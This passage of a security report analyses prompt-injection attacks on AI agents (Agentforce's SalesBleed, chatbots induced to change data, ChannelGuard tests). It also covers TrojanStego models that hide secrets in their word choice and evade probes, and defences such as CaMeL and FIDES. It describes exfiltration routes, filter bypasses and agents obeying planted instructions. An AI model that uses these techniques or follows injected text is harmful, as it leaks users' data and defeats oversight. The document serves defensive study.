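| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
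| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that was safe in one case was not reliably safe in another. In the chat attacks, GPT-oss disclosed no user records, but it did change data. It did so in all ten attempts when the address returned a normal reply and in none when the reply was empty.

The last column shows the effect of stricter standing instructions, which listed the addresses and events the model could use and told it to refuse everything else. With these instructions, every direct attack failed on every model. The planted review still worked every time on Llama 3.3, because the review claimed that the list now included an internal address. Both the list and the review were text in the model's context, so the model's output depended on which one it followed. A review could not have added an address to a list kept in the program that fetches addresses.

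The researchers say that the rules strengthened the attack on Llama, where successes rose from six to ten. But they had also added text to the planted review to get around the rules, and that text could explain the increase. The ten attempts took place in a single conversation, so each one could influence the next. Claude's refusals, for example, became shorter as the attempts went on. Ten successes in one conversation are therefore weaker evidence than ten successes in separate conversations would be.

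GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack tested, but the researchers did not tune the attacks to either model, so the result is weak evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks.

### Putting the checks in ordinary code

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend defences in the prompt, the model, the application and the network. They consider the application's own code the most important layer because it works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. In a safer TicketOracle, the model would generate the name of a concert, and the program would check the name and build the address itself. The network would block requests to internal services unless the assistant clearly needed them. The administrative service would require a password instead of accepting requests from any program on the same machine.

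For databases, the strongest fix is a parameterised query. A programmer writes the query in advance, for example to add up the payments to one supplier in one month, and the model supplies only the supplier and the month, which the database treats as data. However, Anna can then ask only the questions the programmer foresaw. If the model may write whole queries, its text becomes the command and most of this protection disappears. The application can still parse the query, reject deletions and restrict it to certain tables.

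Escaping works well for text on a page if the program does it before the browser displays the text. In SearchLeak, Microsoft's equivalent step came too late. Escaping must also suit the place where the text goes. For example, if a program puts the model's text into a picture's address, escaping the angle brackets doesn't stop the address from carrying a contract price. And if the program escapes everything, Anna loses the headings and links that make long answers readable.

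Strict output formats limit what the model can pass on. A program might accept only a supplier number, a date and an amount. This leaves little room for a command, but the values can still be wrong or belong to someone else, as when the chatbot received valid order numbers and revealed other people's orders.

The missing safeguard there was a limit on access. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the rights it needs for its task. A read-only database account cannot delete anything, whatever the model generates. It could still read every customer's records, so the database also has to restrict each query to what the person asking is allowed to see. Data can still leak, because an assistant acting for Anna needs to read what Anna can read, including the contract prices that an attacker wants.

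Companies have to build many of these checks themselves. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reviewed the ready-made checks in Guardrails AI, a framework for screening model inputs and outputs. Most did not directly apply to their cases, though one for SQL did.

### SalesBleed

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep records of their customers and deals. Its Agentforce platform adds AI agents that can search those records. Another feature, Web-to-Lead, lets anyone submit an enquiry through a form on a company's public website and saves each enquiry as a lead, a record of a potential customer.

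In 2026 researchers at the security company Zenity submitted a lead that contained instructions. Only when an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead did the agent treat part of the stranger's text as instructions. According to 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, the agent could read accounts, which hold customer and deal details, as well as leads. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, points out that the record also stayed in the database, so any later request about it could trigger the instructions again.

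Salesforce had already dealt with an attack through the same form, ForcedLeak, which Noma Labs disclosed in September 2025. In that attack, data left through an expired domain on Salesforce's list of permitted sites. Ravia, whose team found EchoLeak, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak. Salesforce responded by enforcing an allow-list for addresses in the agents' output. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) calls this measure "Trusted URLs Enforcement".

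SalesBleed got past the new check. Antipov writes that the software mishandled some domain endings (the last part of a site's name, such as ".com") and some special character sequences. An address could therefore pass the check even though its site was not on the list. The agent put data from the records into a picture's address, and the employee's browser sent that data when it requested the picture. Agentforce could then show the employee a message that it had blocked the content, although the data had already gone.

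Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the data left through the domain name system (DNS). Before a browser can contact a server, it has to look up the server's numerical address from its name. Whoever owns a domain can run the server that answers lookups for all names under it, and can record each name. If a name contains private data, the lookup can reveal it even if the browser never requests a page or picture. Poireault doesn't explain how SalesBleed used these lookups, and Antipov mentions only the picture request. The two accounts are compatible, because a browser normally looks up the server's name before it requests the picture.

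Data could also leave through Slack's automatic link previews. A separate flaw let Agentforce reply to Slack conversations without asking the user or making clear who had caused the message. A stranger could therefore fill in a web form and get the company's agent to send deceptive messages to employees.

Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June and published them on 24 September. Salesforce repaired the address check on 18 August, according to Poireault, and Zenity confirmed the repair the next day. By 20 August, Slack messages from the agent showed who had initiated them. By 21 September, risky actions in Slack required the user's confirmation by default. 三村 found no CVE number for the flaws and no report of misuse in public documents.

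These fixes mostly limit what a hijacked agent can do, and 三村 stresses that Trusted URLs was not meant to prevent prompt injection. The agent may still mistake a stranger's enquiry for an instruction. Asking an employee to confirm a message helps only if the employee reads it before approving it.

### When another model reads the output

Companies increasingly divide work among several models. One may plan a task, others may search or read documents, and another may write the final answer. Each model's output becomes part of another model's context.

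The fixes for databases and web pages work because databases and browsers follow fixed rules. A browser treats an angle bracket as the start of markup, so software can escape the bracket. When the text goes to another language model, any sentence could influence that model, so there is no fixed set of characters to escape.

A summary can make a planted instruction harder to recognise. Suppose one model summarises a supplier's email for Anna, and a second uses the summaries to plan her week. The email asks the firm to send future drawings to a new address. The summary has to mention this request, because Anna may need to know about it, but it might read only "Send future drawings to the new address", without saying who asked. Because this sentence comes from another model in the system and not directly from the email, the second model may treat it as something Anna has already decided.

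Defences applied to the input don't cover the first model's summary. Even if the software marked every word of the email, as Spotlighting does, the first model would write its summary in normal English, without the marks. The software may never run its email filter on the summary. It could mark the summary too, but only if its designers treated the first model's output as untrusted.

The two models may also run days apart. Many assistants keep notes for later conversations, and ZombieAgent exploited ChatGPT's notes. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a constructed case in which a hostile web page makes the user's browser send a request to the assistant's memory service. The browser is logged in, so the service accepts the request and stores a false payment address. Weeks later the user asks for payment details, and the model finds the false address in its notes.

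That attack never requires a model to read a hostile instruction. The stored note can be a plain false statement, which contains no instruction for a filter to detect. The first fault is in the memory service, which should have checked that the request came from the user. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also want assistants to ask before saving important information, record where each note came from, and treat notes as untrusted when reading them back.

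### ChannelGuard's six checkpoints

*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software can catch hostile text as it moves between models. In its pipeline, a planner divides the user's question into subtasks for three workers, which use a tool and a shared memory. A verifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rates the safety of each worker's output five times, and a final model combines the remaining outputs into an answer.

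ChannelGuard applies the same check at six places:

| Text that it checks | What the check did in the tests |
|---|---|
| User's question, before the planner | Stopped most direct attacks |
| Planner's subtasks, before the workers | Blocked little |
| Tool results, before the workers | Blocked all 30 attacks on each of five models |
| Stored memory, when a worker reads it | Blocked most memory attacks on the two open models |
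| Workers' output, before memory and the verifier | Blocked many attacks through worker messages |
| Combined answers, before the last model | Blocked nothing at the normal setting |

The check has a list of 20 typical attack phrases. A small language model turns each phrase, and each sentence of the incoming text, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. The software measures the similarity with the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The risk score of a text *t* is the highest similarity between any of its sentences *s* and any listed phrase *b*:

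risk(*t*) = max cos(*e*(*s*), *e*(*b*))

Here *e* is the embedding. Scoring each sentence separately keeps an attacker from hiding one hostile sentence in a long, harmless document. The software blocks text that scores 0.60 or more, keeps only the first two sentences if the score is at least 0.42 but below 0.60, and passes anything lower unchanged.

Hossain and colleagues tested each combination of attack and model with 30 questions. They counted an attack as successful if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer, so the tests did not measure theft of data. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first without ChannelGuard and then with it.

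| Attack | GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the user's question | 33.3 → 16.7 | 80.0 → 3.3 | 76.7 → 10.0 |
| Instruction in a tool result | 0 → 0 | 6.7 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Instruction placed directly in memory | 0 → 0 | 3.3 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Pressure on all workers to give one answer | not tested | 6.7 → 0 | 6.7 → 6.7 |
| Reworded instruction | 66.7 → 66.7 | 63.3 → 60.0 | 56.7 → 56.7 |

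The large improvements came from the first checkpoint, which screens the user's question like any other input filter. Without it, direct attacks on Qwen and Llama succeeded almost as often as with no defence. Removing any of the other checkpoints made no difference on those two models, though the researchers tested this only with direct attacks.

There is less evidence that the checkpoints between models work. ChannelGuard blocked every attack in a tool result, but without it only two of the 30 had succeeded against Qwen and none against the other four models. Without ChannelGuard, none of the 90 attacks through tools and memory succeeded against GPT-5, but Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which hosted the model, had filtered out 54 of them. A company that moved to another host could lose that protection without noticing. Hossain and colleagues call such protection "borrowed safety" and want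 developers to report which layer stopped each attack.

Each ChannelGuard check takes about five milliseconds and makes no call to a large model. Using it did not change accuracy on 30 mathematics problems. It blocked no harmless questions on the open models and about 3% of them on GPT-5.

### Why rewording defeats the checkpoints

An attacker who knows the phrase list can reword the instruction, and ChannelGuard then does almost nothing. The tool and memory checkpoints use the same list, so they would probably miss reworded text too. Adding phrases may not fix this. When the list grew from 5 to 20 and then 50 phrases, the success rate of direct attacks on GPT-5 rose from 6.7% to 10.0% and then 16.7%, though with 30 questions these differences may be due to chance.

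Other defences worked better. A filter based on Claude stopped every reworded attack on Qwen and Llama, but 43.3% of them succeeded against GPT-5. The filter requires an extra model call, and in these tests it screened only the user's question.

Models also reword text without any attacker's help. One memory attack built its instruction gradually in ordinary-looking notes. The memory checkpoint blocked it in all 30 runs on Qwen and on Llama, but in none on GPT-5. The checkpoint applies the same rule whichever model is running, so Hossain and colleagues suggest that the models had changed the text before it reached memory. On GPT-5, Azure's filter and the model itself also stopped some attacks before the checkpoint could act.

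Shortening suspicious text was unreliable as well. When ChannelGuard cut a user's question to its first two sentences, the result was safe only 77% of the time on GPT-5, 51% on Qwen and 41% on Llama. An instruction in those sentences survives the cut, and the software then passes it on as already dealt with. Shortened tool results caused no failures in the tests. The researchers suggest that the first checkpoint should only block text or let it through, but did not test this version.

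Strict formats work better when one model needs only a few facts from another. If the planner needs a delivery date, the software can accept a date and discard everything else the first model wrote. Strict formats don't work for a summary, which has to be free text.

Software can record where free text came from. If a stranger's email contributed to a summary, the software treats the summary as untrusted however a model words it, along with any note based on it. It can then refuse to send a message or make a payment based on that note alone. CaMeL, a design that researchers have also adapted to several agents, tracks the origin of data this way. But the untrusted label spreads. Most of the information Anna's assistant has comes from other people's emails, so before long nearly all its notes would be untrusted, and it would have to ask her about almost everything it does with them.

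## Altered model weights that hide data in ordinary prose: TrojanStego

Some organisations run a language model on their own computers so that no outside company sees their data. Anna's firm could download a free model, install it on a server with no internet connection, and use it to read contracts and draft letters. No browser or tool could then send anything out, but the firm would still send the letters. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) showed that a tampered model can hide private data in such text.

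TrojanStego describes an attacker who takes an openly available model and trains it further to hide parts of its input in its output. The attacker publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face as an improved tool for answering email or summarising documents. A company downloads the model and runs it on private files. The attacker can then decode the hidden data from the company's published reports or from its reply to a harmless email. Hugging Face lets publishers ask people to identify themselves before downloading a model, so the attacker could also learn whose text to look for.

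The attacker needs no access to the firm's computers and puts nothing hostile into the model's context. Every contract and email can be genuine, so an input filter has nothing to catch, and marking or encoding the text doesn't help either. The altered model runs in the same software as the original, with no unusual code that might raise suspicion. An allow-list of web addresses doesn't stop the leak when an employee chooses to send the letter.

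### How a choice of words carries data

*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) introduces steganography with a puzzle from 1984. Two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. If they encrypted the plan, the warden would see that they were hiding something and stop the letters, so they have to hide it in letters that look ordinary. TrojanStego differs from the puzzle in that the firm sending the text doesn't know it contains a hidden message.

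Ordinary prose can hide data because the same message can be worded in many acceptable ways. A reply to a supplier can begin with "Thanks for your offer" or "Thank you for your offer", and neither would seem odd. If two people had agreed that the first meant yes and the second meant no, the opening would carry one bit, just as an agent's choice between two web pages does.

Meier and colleagues applied this to every token. Each token in a model's vocabulary has a number, and their main scheme splits the vocabulary into two groups. Tokens with even numbers stand for 0 and tokens with odd numbers stand for 1. In the paper's example, the secret is the two letters "os", and the user asks how to get a berth for a sailboat. In ASCII, a standard code for text, the letter "o" is 01101111. The first eight tokens of the reply spell it out:

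| Token | A | harbor | with | a | sail | boat | , | nice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 32 | 57511 | 449 | 264 | 30503 | 38865 | 11 | 6555 |
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The next eight tokens encode the "s". They include the words "Getting an harbor", which show that the scheme can introduce grammatical errors. The bit at that point was 1, which required a token with an odd number, and "an" has an odd number while "a" has an even one.

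### What the altered models transmitted

TrojanStego altered two small models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, each with about eight billion parameters. Each secret was four lowercase letters, or 32 bits in ASCII, and followed a label such as "Key" in the user's request. The table shows the results for secrets that the models had not seen in training.

| Model | Prompts | Correct bits | Whole secret correct |
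|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Familiar | 99.2% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Unfamiliar | 97.1% | 56.1% |
| Ministral 8B | Familiar | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| Ministral 8B | Unfamiliar | 92.1% | 59.7% |

The abstract gives 87% as the accuracy on "held-out prompts", meaning prompts kept out of the training data, but according to the detailed results, the prompts were familiar and only the secrets were new. With unfamiliar prompts, the same Llama model transmitted the whole secret 56% of the time. TrojanStego also tests two models made with a kind of training that takes fewer resources and changes far fewer weights. One of them did slightly better than 87% on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones the two models' rates were only 26.7% and 15.2%.

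An attacker who obtains several texts that contain the same hidden secret can take the majority value for each bit. With three outputs, this raised Ministral's success rate on familiar prompts from 78% to 97%, and Llama's to 100%.

The 32-bit secrets hold only about 19 bits of information, because four lowercase letters have 456,976 possible combinations. A six-digit contract price would take 48 bits in the same code. For secrets of 40 to 64 bits, the share of correct bits fell to between 80% and 88%. At those rates, if errors were independent, a 48-bit secret would arrive intact less than 1% of the time. Meier and colleagues expect training on longer secrets to improve accuracy.

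Changing the label to "Password" or adding unrelated text before the request had little effect, but placing the secret in the middle of a long passage lowered the share of correct bits from 96% to 71%, compared with 50% for guessing alone. The researchers call 71% high for a case the models had not been trained on. This case is also the most like a real contract, in which a price appears among pages of other text.

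The altered models did worse on some ordinary tasks. The fully retrained Llama lost 11.3% on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, and roughly kept its scores on two others. The largest losses were on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about the form of its answer. Llama lost up to 19.4% on this test and Ministral up to 55.3%. The researchers suspect that a model has trouble following such instructions when half its vocabulary is unavailable at each step. A company that tested the model before adopting it might notice these losses, although an attacker could advertise the model for a narrow task that few people test.

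### Whether readers notice

The researchers' own experiment gives little support to the abstract's claim that the altered models "can evade human detection". Three annotators tried to pick the altered model's answer from each of 100 pairs. Their majority vote was right for 91% of the Llama pairs and 86% of the Ministral pairs. They also judged 200 answers one at a time, half of them from an altered model, and were right about 79% of the time for Llama and 80% for Ministral. Guessing would have given 50% in both tests. The annotators mentioned odd spellings and capital letters, which appear when the best token is in the wrong group.

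The annotators worked in the research group and knew that some answers came from an altered model. Meier and colleagues reasonably argue that ordinary readers would have no such warning. A supplier who reads "an harbor" in a letter from Anna will probably assume it is a typo. But the experiment did not include unwarned readers, so nobody knows how many would become suspicious. A security team examining a new model would also be looking for oddities, as the annotators were.

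### Removing or disrupting the message

Further training on examples without hidden messages quickly removed the behaviour. After about 1,500 examples, the share of bits decoded correctly had fallen from 96% to 65%, and no secret was recovered in full. After 7,000 examples, it was 50%, no better than chance. The examples came from the same collection of prompts that the researchers had used to alter the models, so a company using its own documents might need more of them. The company also couldn't check whether the training had worked, because it wouldn't know how to decode the text.

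Other hidden behaviours are harder to remove. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a behaviour planted in a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that more specialised training has worked better on some models.

Rewording the output damages the hidden message without changing the model. If Anna replaces one token, the new one has a 50% chance of being in the wrong group. If she replaces eight of the 32 tokens that carry the secret, the chance that it survives intact is 1 in 256. Adding or deleting a single token does more damage, because it shifts every later bit.

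A model can repeat the secret later in a long text, so editing the opening lines may not be enough to remove it. When Meier and colleagues read the secret from later stretches of the output, 96 to 98% of the bits were correct for Llama and 80 to 89% for Ministral. They tested unedited text, so these figures don't measure how much of the secret would survive a thorough rewrite. They list paraphrasing as an effective defence against their scheme.

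In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested automatic rewriting against a related kind of hidden message, which software encodes by swapping words for synonyms in model-generated text. When they rewrote every output, the receiver failed to recover 103 of 104 messages in full. When they rewrote only the outputs flagged by a detector set to avoid false alarms, they stopped just one message. With a more sensitive detector, rewriting stopped more messages but also altered 35 of 104 clean outputs.

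Anna's firm would therefore do better to rewrite everything with a different model from the one it suspects. Someone would then have to check each letter again, because a small change in wording can alter what the firm has promised.

### A version that outsiders cannot easily decode

Anyone who guesses the rule about odd and even numbers, including a defender, can read the hidden message. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) trained simple classifiers that learned to decode the original scheme's output perfectly. The researchers then built a version that divides the vocabulary into groups using a secret key and the model's embedding of each token. Without the key, an outsider would need many samples to work out which group each token belongs to.

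The new version also transmitted more secrets, apparently because it was easier for the models to learn. On prompts like those in the 2025 paper, the rate of exact recovery rose from 17% to 30% for one Llama model and from 24% to 43% for one Ministral model. It rose from 9% to 19% for a much larger Llama, with 70 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on fewer examples and a different kind of prompt. All three starting rates are far below 87%, though the two teams trained and tested their models differently.

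An attacker also has to predict what the victim will ask for. Models that Westphal and colleagues trained on everyday questions transmitted at most 5% of secrets correctly when asked to summarise a Wikipedia passage. Some models trained on Wikipedia passages did much better with unfamiliar requests.

### Why statistics on the output are a weak test

Detectors for steganography usually compare a suspicious text with normal text and measure how much their word probabilities differ. This works poorly for a fine-tuned model, which is one trained further for a particular purpose. Its text is supposed to differ from the original model's, so a difference alone doesn't indicate a hidden message.

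Westphal and colleagues calculated how small the difference between the original and altered models' probabilities can be. Suppose the original model gives its first choice for the next token a probability of 50%, its second choice 30%, and all other tokens 20% together. If the hidden message requires the second choice, the altered model only has to make the top two equally likely, at about 40% each. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, is then about 0.026 nats, much less than ordinary fine-tuning causes.

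TrojanStego applies this example to a scheme with 1,024 groups, which would carry ten bits in each token. But with so many groups, even the best token in the required group will usually have a probability far below 30%, and choosing it would change the text much more. The example is more realistic for two groups, where a good token is often available in either one. In the paper's measurements, most of the altered models stayed within the range of heavy fine-tuning, but a fully retrained Ministral wrote noticeably worse text.

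There are also few suitable detectors. Yan and colleagues reviewed 148 methods for hiding messages in text and 60 for detecting them, and list only five of the detectors as adaptable to large language models. Some hiding methods leave the probability of every token unchanged, so the text alone contains no statistical evidence of a hidden message. But someone who only publishes weights can't use those methods, because they require control over the software that picks the tokens.

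### Looking inside the model

A company that has downloaded a model can also examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. Westphal and colleagues gave each language model 1,000 requests, each containing a different known secret. They trained probes, which are small statistical models, to predict the secret from the activations computed while the model wrote its answer.

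An unaltered model also reads the secret, so a probe can find some trace of it in that model too. The evidence of tampering is that the secret is easier to recover from the suspect model than from the original. Probes did up to 33% better on the altered models, and the difference was clearest in the final layer. When the researchers knew how the vocabulary was divided, their probes usually predicted 95 to 100% of the hidden bits in that layer, compared with about 60% in the original models.

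A second type of probe, which required no knowledge of the scheme, also found a difference in most models, even when the researchers had scrambled the message so that nobody could decode it from the text. The fully retrained Ministral was again an exception in that test.

A defender using this method needs the suspect model's weights, the original model and a good idea of what the attacker wants. A model altered to leak contract prices might do nothing unusual with a four-letter test code.

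An attacker may also train a model to evade the probes. *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. At first, two types of probe together flagged all the altered models, although each type missed one. The researchers then trained the models to make the secret harder for probes to find. After this training, neither type flagged any of the five models, which still transmitted 58 to 79% of the secrets exactly.

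The researchers got the probes working again by using test prompts that repeated one sentence pattern and changed only the topic, instead of varied requests. This left less variation to disguise the secret, and both types of probe could again tell all five models from their originals. The researchers still warn against treating probes as "complete defenses". Defences against prompt injection had also looked strong until Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks against them, and an attacker who knew about the narrower prompts might get around those too.

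### Checking a model before installing it

Most tools that scan weights look for another kind of tampering, a backdoor that stays inactive until a trigger phrase appears in the input. Models with such backdoors tend to memorise the examples used to plant them. Microsoft's scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of these examples, then searches the fragments for possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

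Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The output of a TrojanStego model changes with each secret and each question, so the scanner may well miss it. Sampling text from a model can also fail to reveal ordinary backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 random texts from a model with a planted behaviour involving Harry Potter had anything to do with that behaviour.

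Another method looks for the trigger in the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), it found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that the researchers had planted in two small models. When the attacker had prepared for the method, it found no part of the trigger in any of 16 backdoors.

A company can also check where a model came from. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for cryptographic signatures on models. A valid signature proves that the files come from a particular publisher and that nobody has changed them since they were signed. Checking it would expose an outsider who altered a signed model and passed it off as the original. But in the TrojanStego scenario, the attacker is the publisher and can give the altered model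 a valid signature.

Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, and their publishers don't have to state which model they started from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that over 60% of the models have no documented parent. A hash, a short code computed from a file, can't identify the parent because it stops matching after any change to the weights (*Training Leaves Traces*, 2026). Bin Adil and Aamir's tool instead compares samples of a model's weights with those of known base models. In a test on real models, it identified the correct parent for all 13 that had one among the candidates.

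The tool should correctly identify a TrojanStego model as a fine-tuned version of Llama, but this would reveal nothing about the hidden behaviour. The result could still help a defender, because the probes need the original model for comparison.

### How practical the attack is

Nobody has publicly reported a theft by this method. In 2025 Meier and colleagues wrote that the problem existed only in models they had made themselves. Criminals do publish malicious models, but the known cases use simpler techniques. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. Their makers had tampered with the template that formats each conversation, and some had also hidden a program in an unused part of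 the file, but none had altered the weights. Düzgün's scanner looks for these signs, so it would have missed a model like TrojanStego.

For the attack to work, a target has to choose the altered model over the original, use it for roughly the expected kind of request, and release the output almost unedited. The attacker then has to find that text and know where the model's output begins. Even then, the published versions leak only about four characters. An attacker who wants Anna's correspondence would do much better with an email like the one in EchoLeak.

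Four characters can still be enough to steal a PIN. Some of the limits have also eased since 2025. In the follow-up study by Westphal and colleagues, the ordinary altered models could hide any four keyboard characters, and their average score across six benchmarks fell by only 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. A drop that small would be hard to spot in routine testing. All the models in these experiments were small by current standards, except the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which had the lowest success rates.

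Anna's firm can reduce the risk without having to detect hidden data, by taking models only from publishers it has good reason to trust and keeping confidential files away from any model that drafts text for outsiders. An output filter that searches for known secrets would miss a price that is never written out in the text. Information-flow control could hold back every letter drafted from a confidential file, but if the firm then asked Anna to approve each one, she could miss the price even after reading carefully.

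## Separating planning from reading: CaMeL and FIDES

Information-flow control labels data with where it came from and who may see it, then blocks any action that would send the data where its labels forbid. Computer scientists have worked on the method since the 1970s, but it is awkward to apply to a language model. Once a stranger's email is in the context, it can influence everything the model writes afterwards, so the software has to treat all later output as untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs published in 2025, reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the assistant's actions.

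### Two models with different privileges

CaMeL and FIDES both build on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two models. The planner can use tools but reads only trusted text, such as Anna's request and the developer's instructions. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. The two can be copies of the same model with different access.

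When the planner needs information from an email, it has the quarantined model read the email. Ordinary software stores the answer under a name, such as "answer 1", and gives the planner only the name. The planner can then tell the mail tool to send "answer 1" to the site manager without reading the answer itself. A hostile email may mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot send or open anything.

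### CaMeL: the program comes first

In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, the planner writes a complete Python program for the task before the software fetches any email. An interpreter then runs the program, records which data each value depends on, and checks security policies at every tool call (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

Suppose Anna asks her assistant to tell the site manager when the crane will arrive, which the supplier has told her by email. The planner might write this program, shown here in simplified form:

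```
email = latest_email(sender="crane supplier")
date = ask_quarantined_model("When does the crane arrive?", email)
send_email(to="site manager", text=date)
```

In the ordinary case, the interpreter fetches the email and records that it came from the supplier. The quarantined model reads the email and returns "Monday", and the interpreter records that this answer depends on the email. The interpreter then checks the policy, which allows a delivery date from a supplier to go to a colleague, and sends the message.

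Suppose the email also contains an instruction to send the contract prices to a stranger. The planner wrote the program without seeing the email, so the program still has no step that looks up prices or writes to a stranger. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only return text, so at worst the site manager receives a wrong date or a strange message. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a step.

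A fixed program is not enough when the email supplies the details of an action. If Anna asks the assistant to send the supplier whichever document he requested, the program has to take the document's name from his email, and a hostile email could name the price list. The program would still run as planned, so only the policy could prevent the leak. The interpreter has recorded that the price list came from a folder the supplier may not read, so it does not send the file.

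### FIDES: labels on every value

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Its planner chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, instead of writing a whole program in advance. The software labels every message, tool result and tool call.

Each label has two parts. The integrity part is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality part can be as simple as "public" or "secret", or it can list the people who may read the data. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people on both lists may read it. For example, the firm's price list might be trusted and readable by Anna and the site manager, while an email from the supplier is untrusted and readable by Anna and the supplier. A summary of both gets this label, where ⊔ is the symbol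 for combining labels:

(trusted, {Anna, site manager}) ⊔ (untrusted, {Anna, supplier}) = (untrusted, {Anna})

Two basic policies use these labels. The integrity policy allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if everything that led to it is trusted. The confidentiality policy allows data to be sent only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. With the confidentiality policy alone, a hostile email could still determine the assistant's next action, but it could not cause the assistant to send data to anyone not allowed to read it. The assistant could send private data to an outsider if only the integrity policy applied, but only on the basis of trusted text, so the system would treat the action as one Anna intended.

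If the planner read every tool result, one email from a stranger would make the rest of the session untrusted. FIDES therefore hides any part of a result that would worsen the context's label. It stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For example, the planner may see the date of a bank transaction but not the description that a stranger wrote. As in CaMeL, the planner can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model read it.

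### Releasing a small answer

In some tasks, the planner's next step depends on what an email contains. Suppose Anna asks the assistant to check three new emails and create a calendar entry if one of them proposes a meeting. The planner needs that information before it can choose the next step, but reading the emails would expose it to any instructions in them.

FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and the software enforces this format. The label records the format along with the two usual parts. Formats are ranked by how much information they can carry, with a yes-or-no answer lowest, then a choice from a list, then free text. A policy can then let the planner act on an untrusted yes or no but not on untrusted free text. Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to be enough for a prompt injection.

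An attacker can still choose the answer. A false "yes" that creates a calendar entry does little harm, but one that releases a payment could be expensive. Twenty yes-or-no answers can also carry 20 bits together, much as ZombieAgent carried text out of ChatGPT one character at a time. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main tests because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

### What FIDES guarantees

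The strictest guarantee in this field is noninterference. For secrecy, it means that changing the secret data never changes anything an outsider can observe. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) credits FIDES with a noninterference theorem in one place and describes its guarantee as "explicit secrecy" in another. Costa and colleagues call it explicit secrecy, a weaker guarantee that, for a given sequence of actions, secret data cannot affect what those actions write where outsiders can see it. Their proof treats the model as deterministic, although the output of real models depends partly on chance.

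Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from the agent's choice of actions, which is the kind of leak behind the Memory Heist. Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as too restrictive, because under it the assistant could do almost nothing visible after reading something secret. They also don't address leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

An agent can leak data through its choices even without a planted instruction. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to clean up a list that mixed a person's real private records with invented ones. The agent refused to delete the real records, and so revealed which they were. On an agent with live Gmail and Notion accounts, this exposed 34.7% of the private items despite an existing privacy defence. Their system, which runs outside the agent's model and checks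 every write and share, reduced the figure to zero.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used to test Spotlighting, simulates a Slack workspace, a bank account, a travel service, and an office with email, a calendar and files. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals. Pairing each task with every attack goal in the same setting gives 949 tests. Each test checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

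Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o, using the fixed attack that worked best against that model. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, by their count, and then the percentage of ordinary tasks each system completed when not under attack.

| System | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
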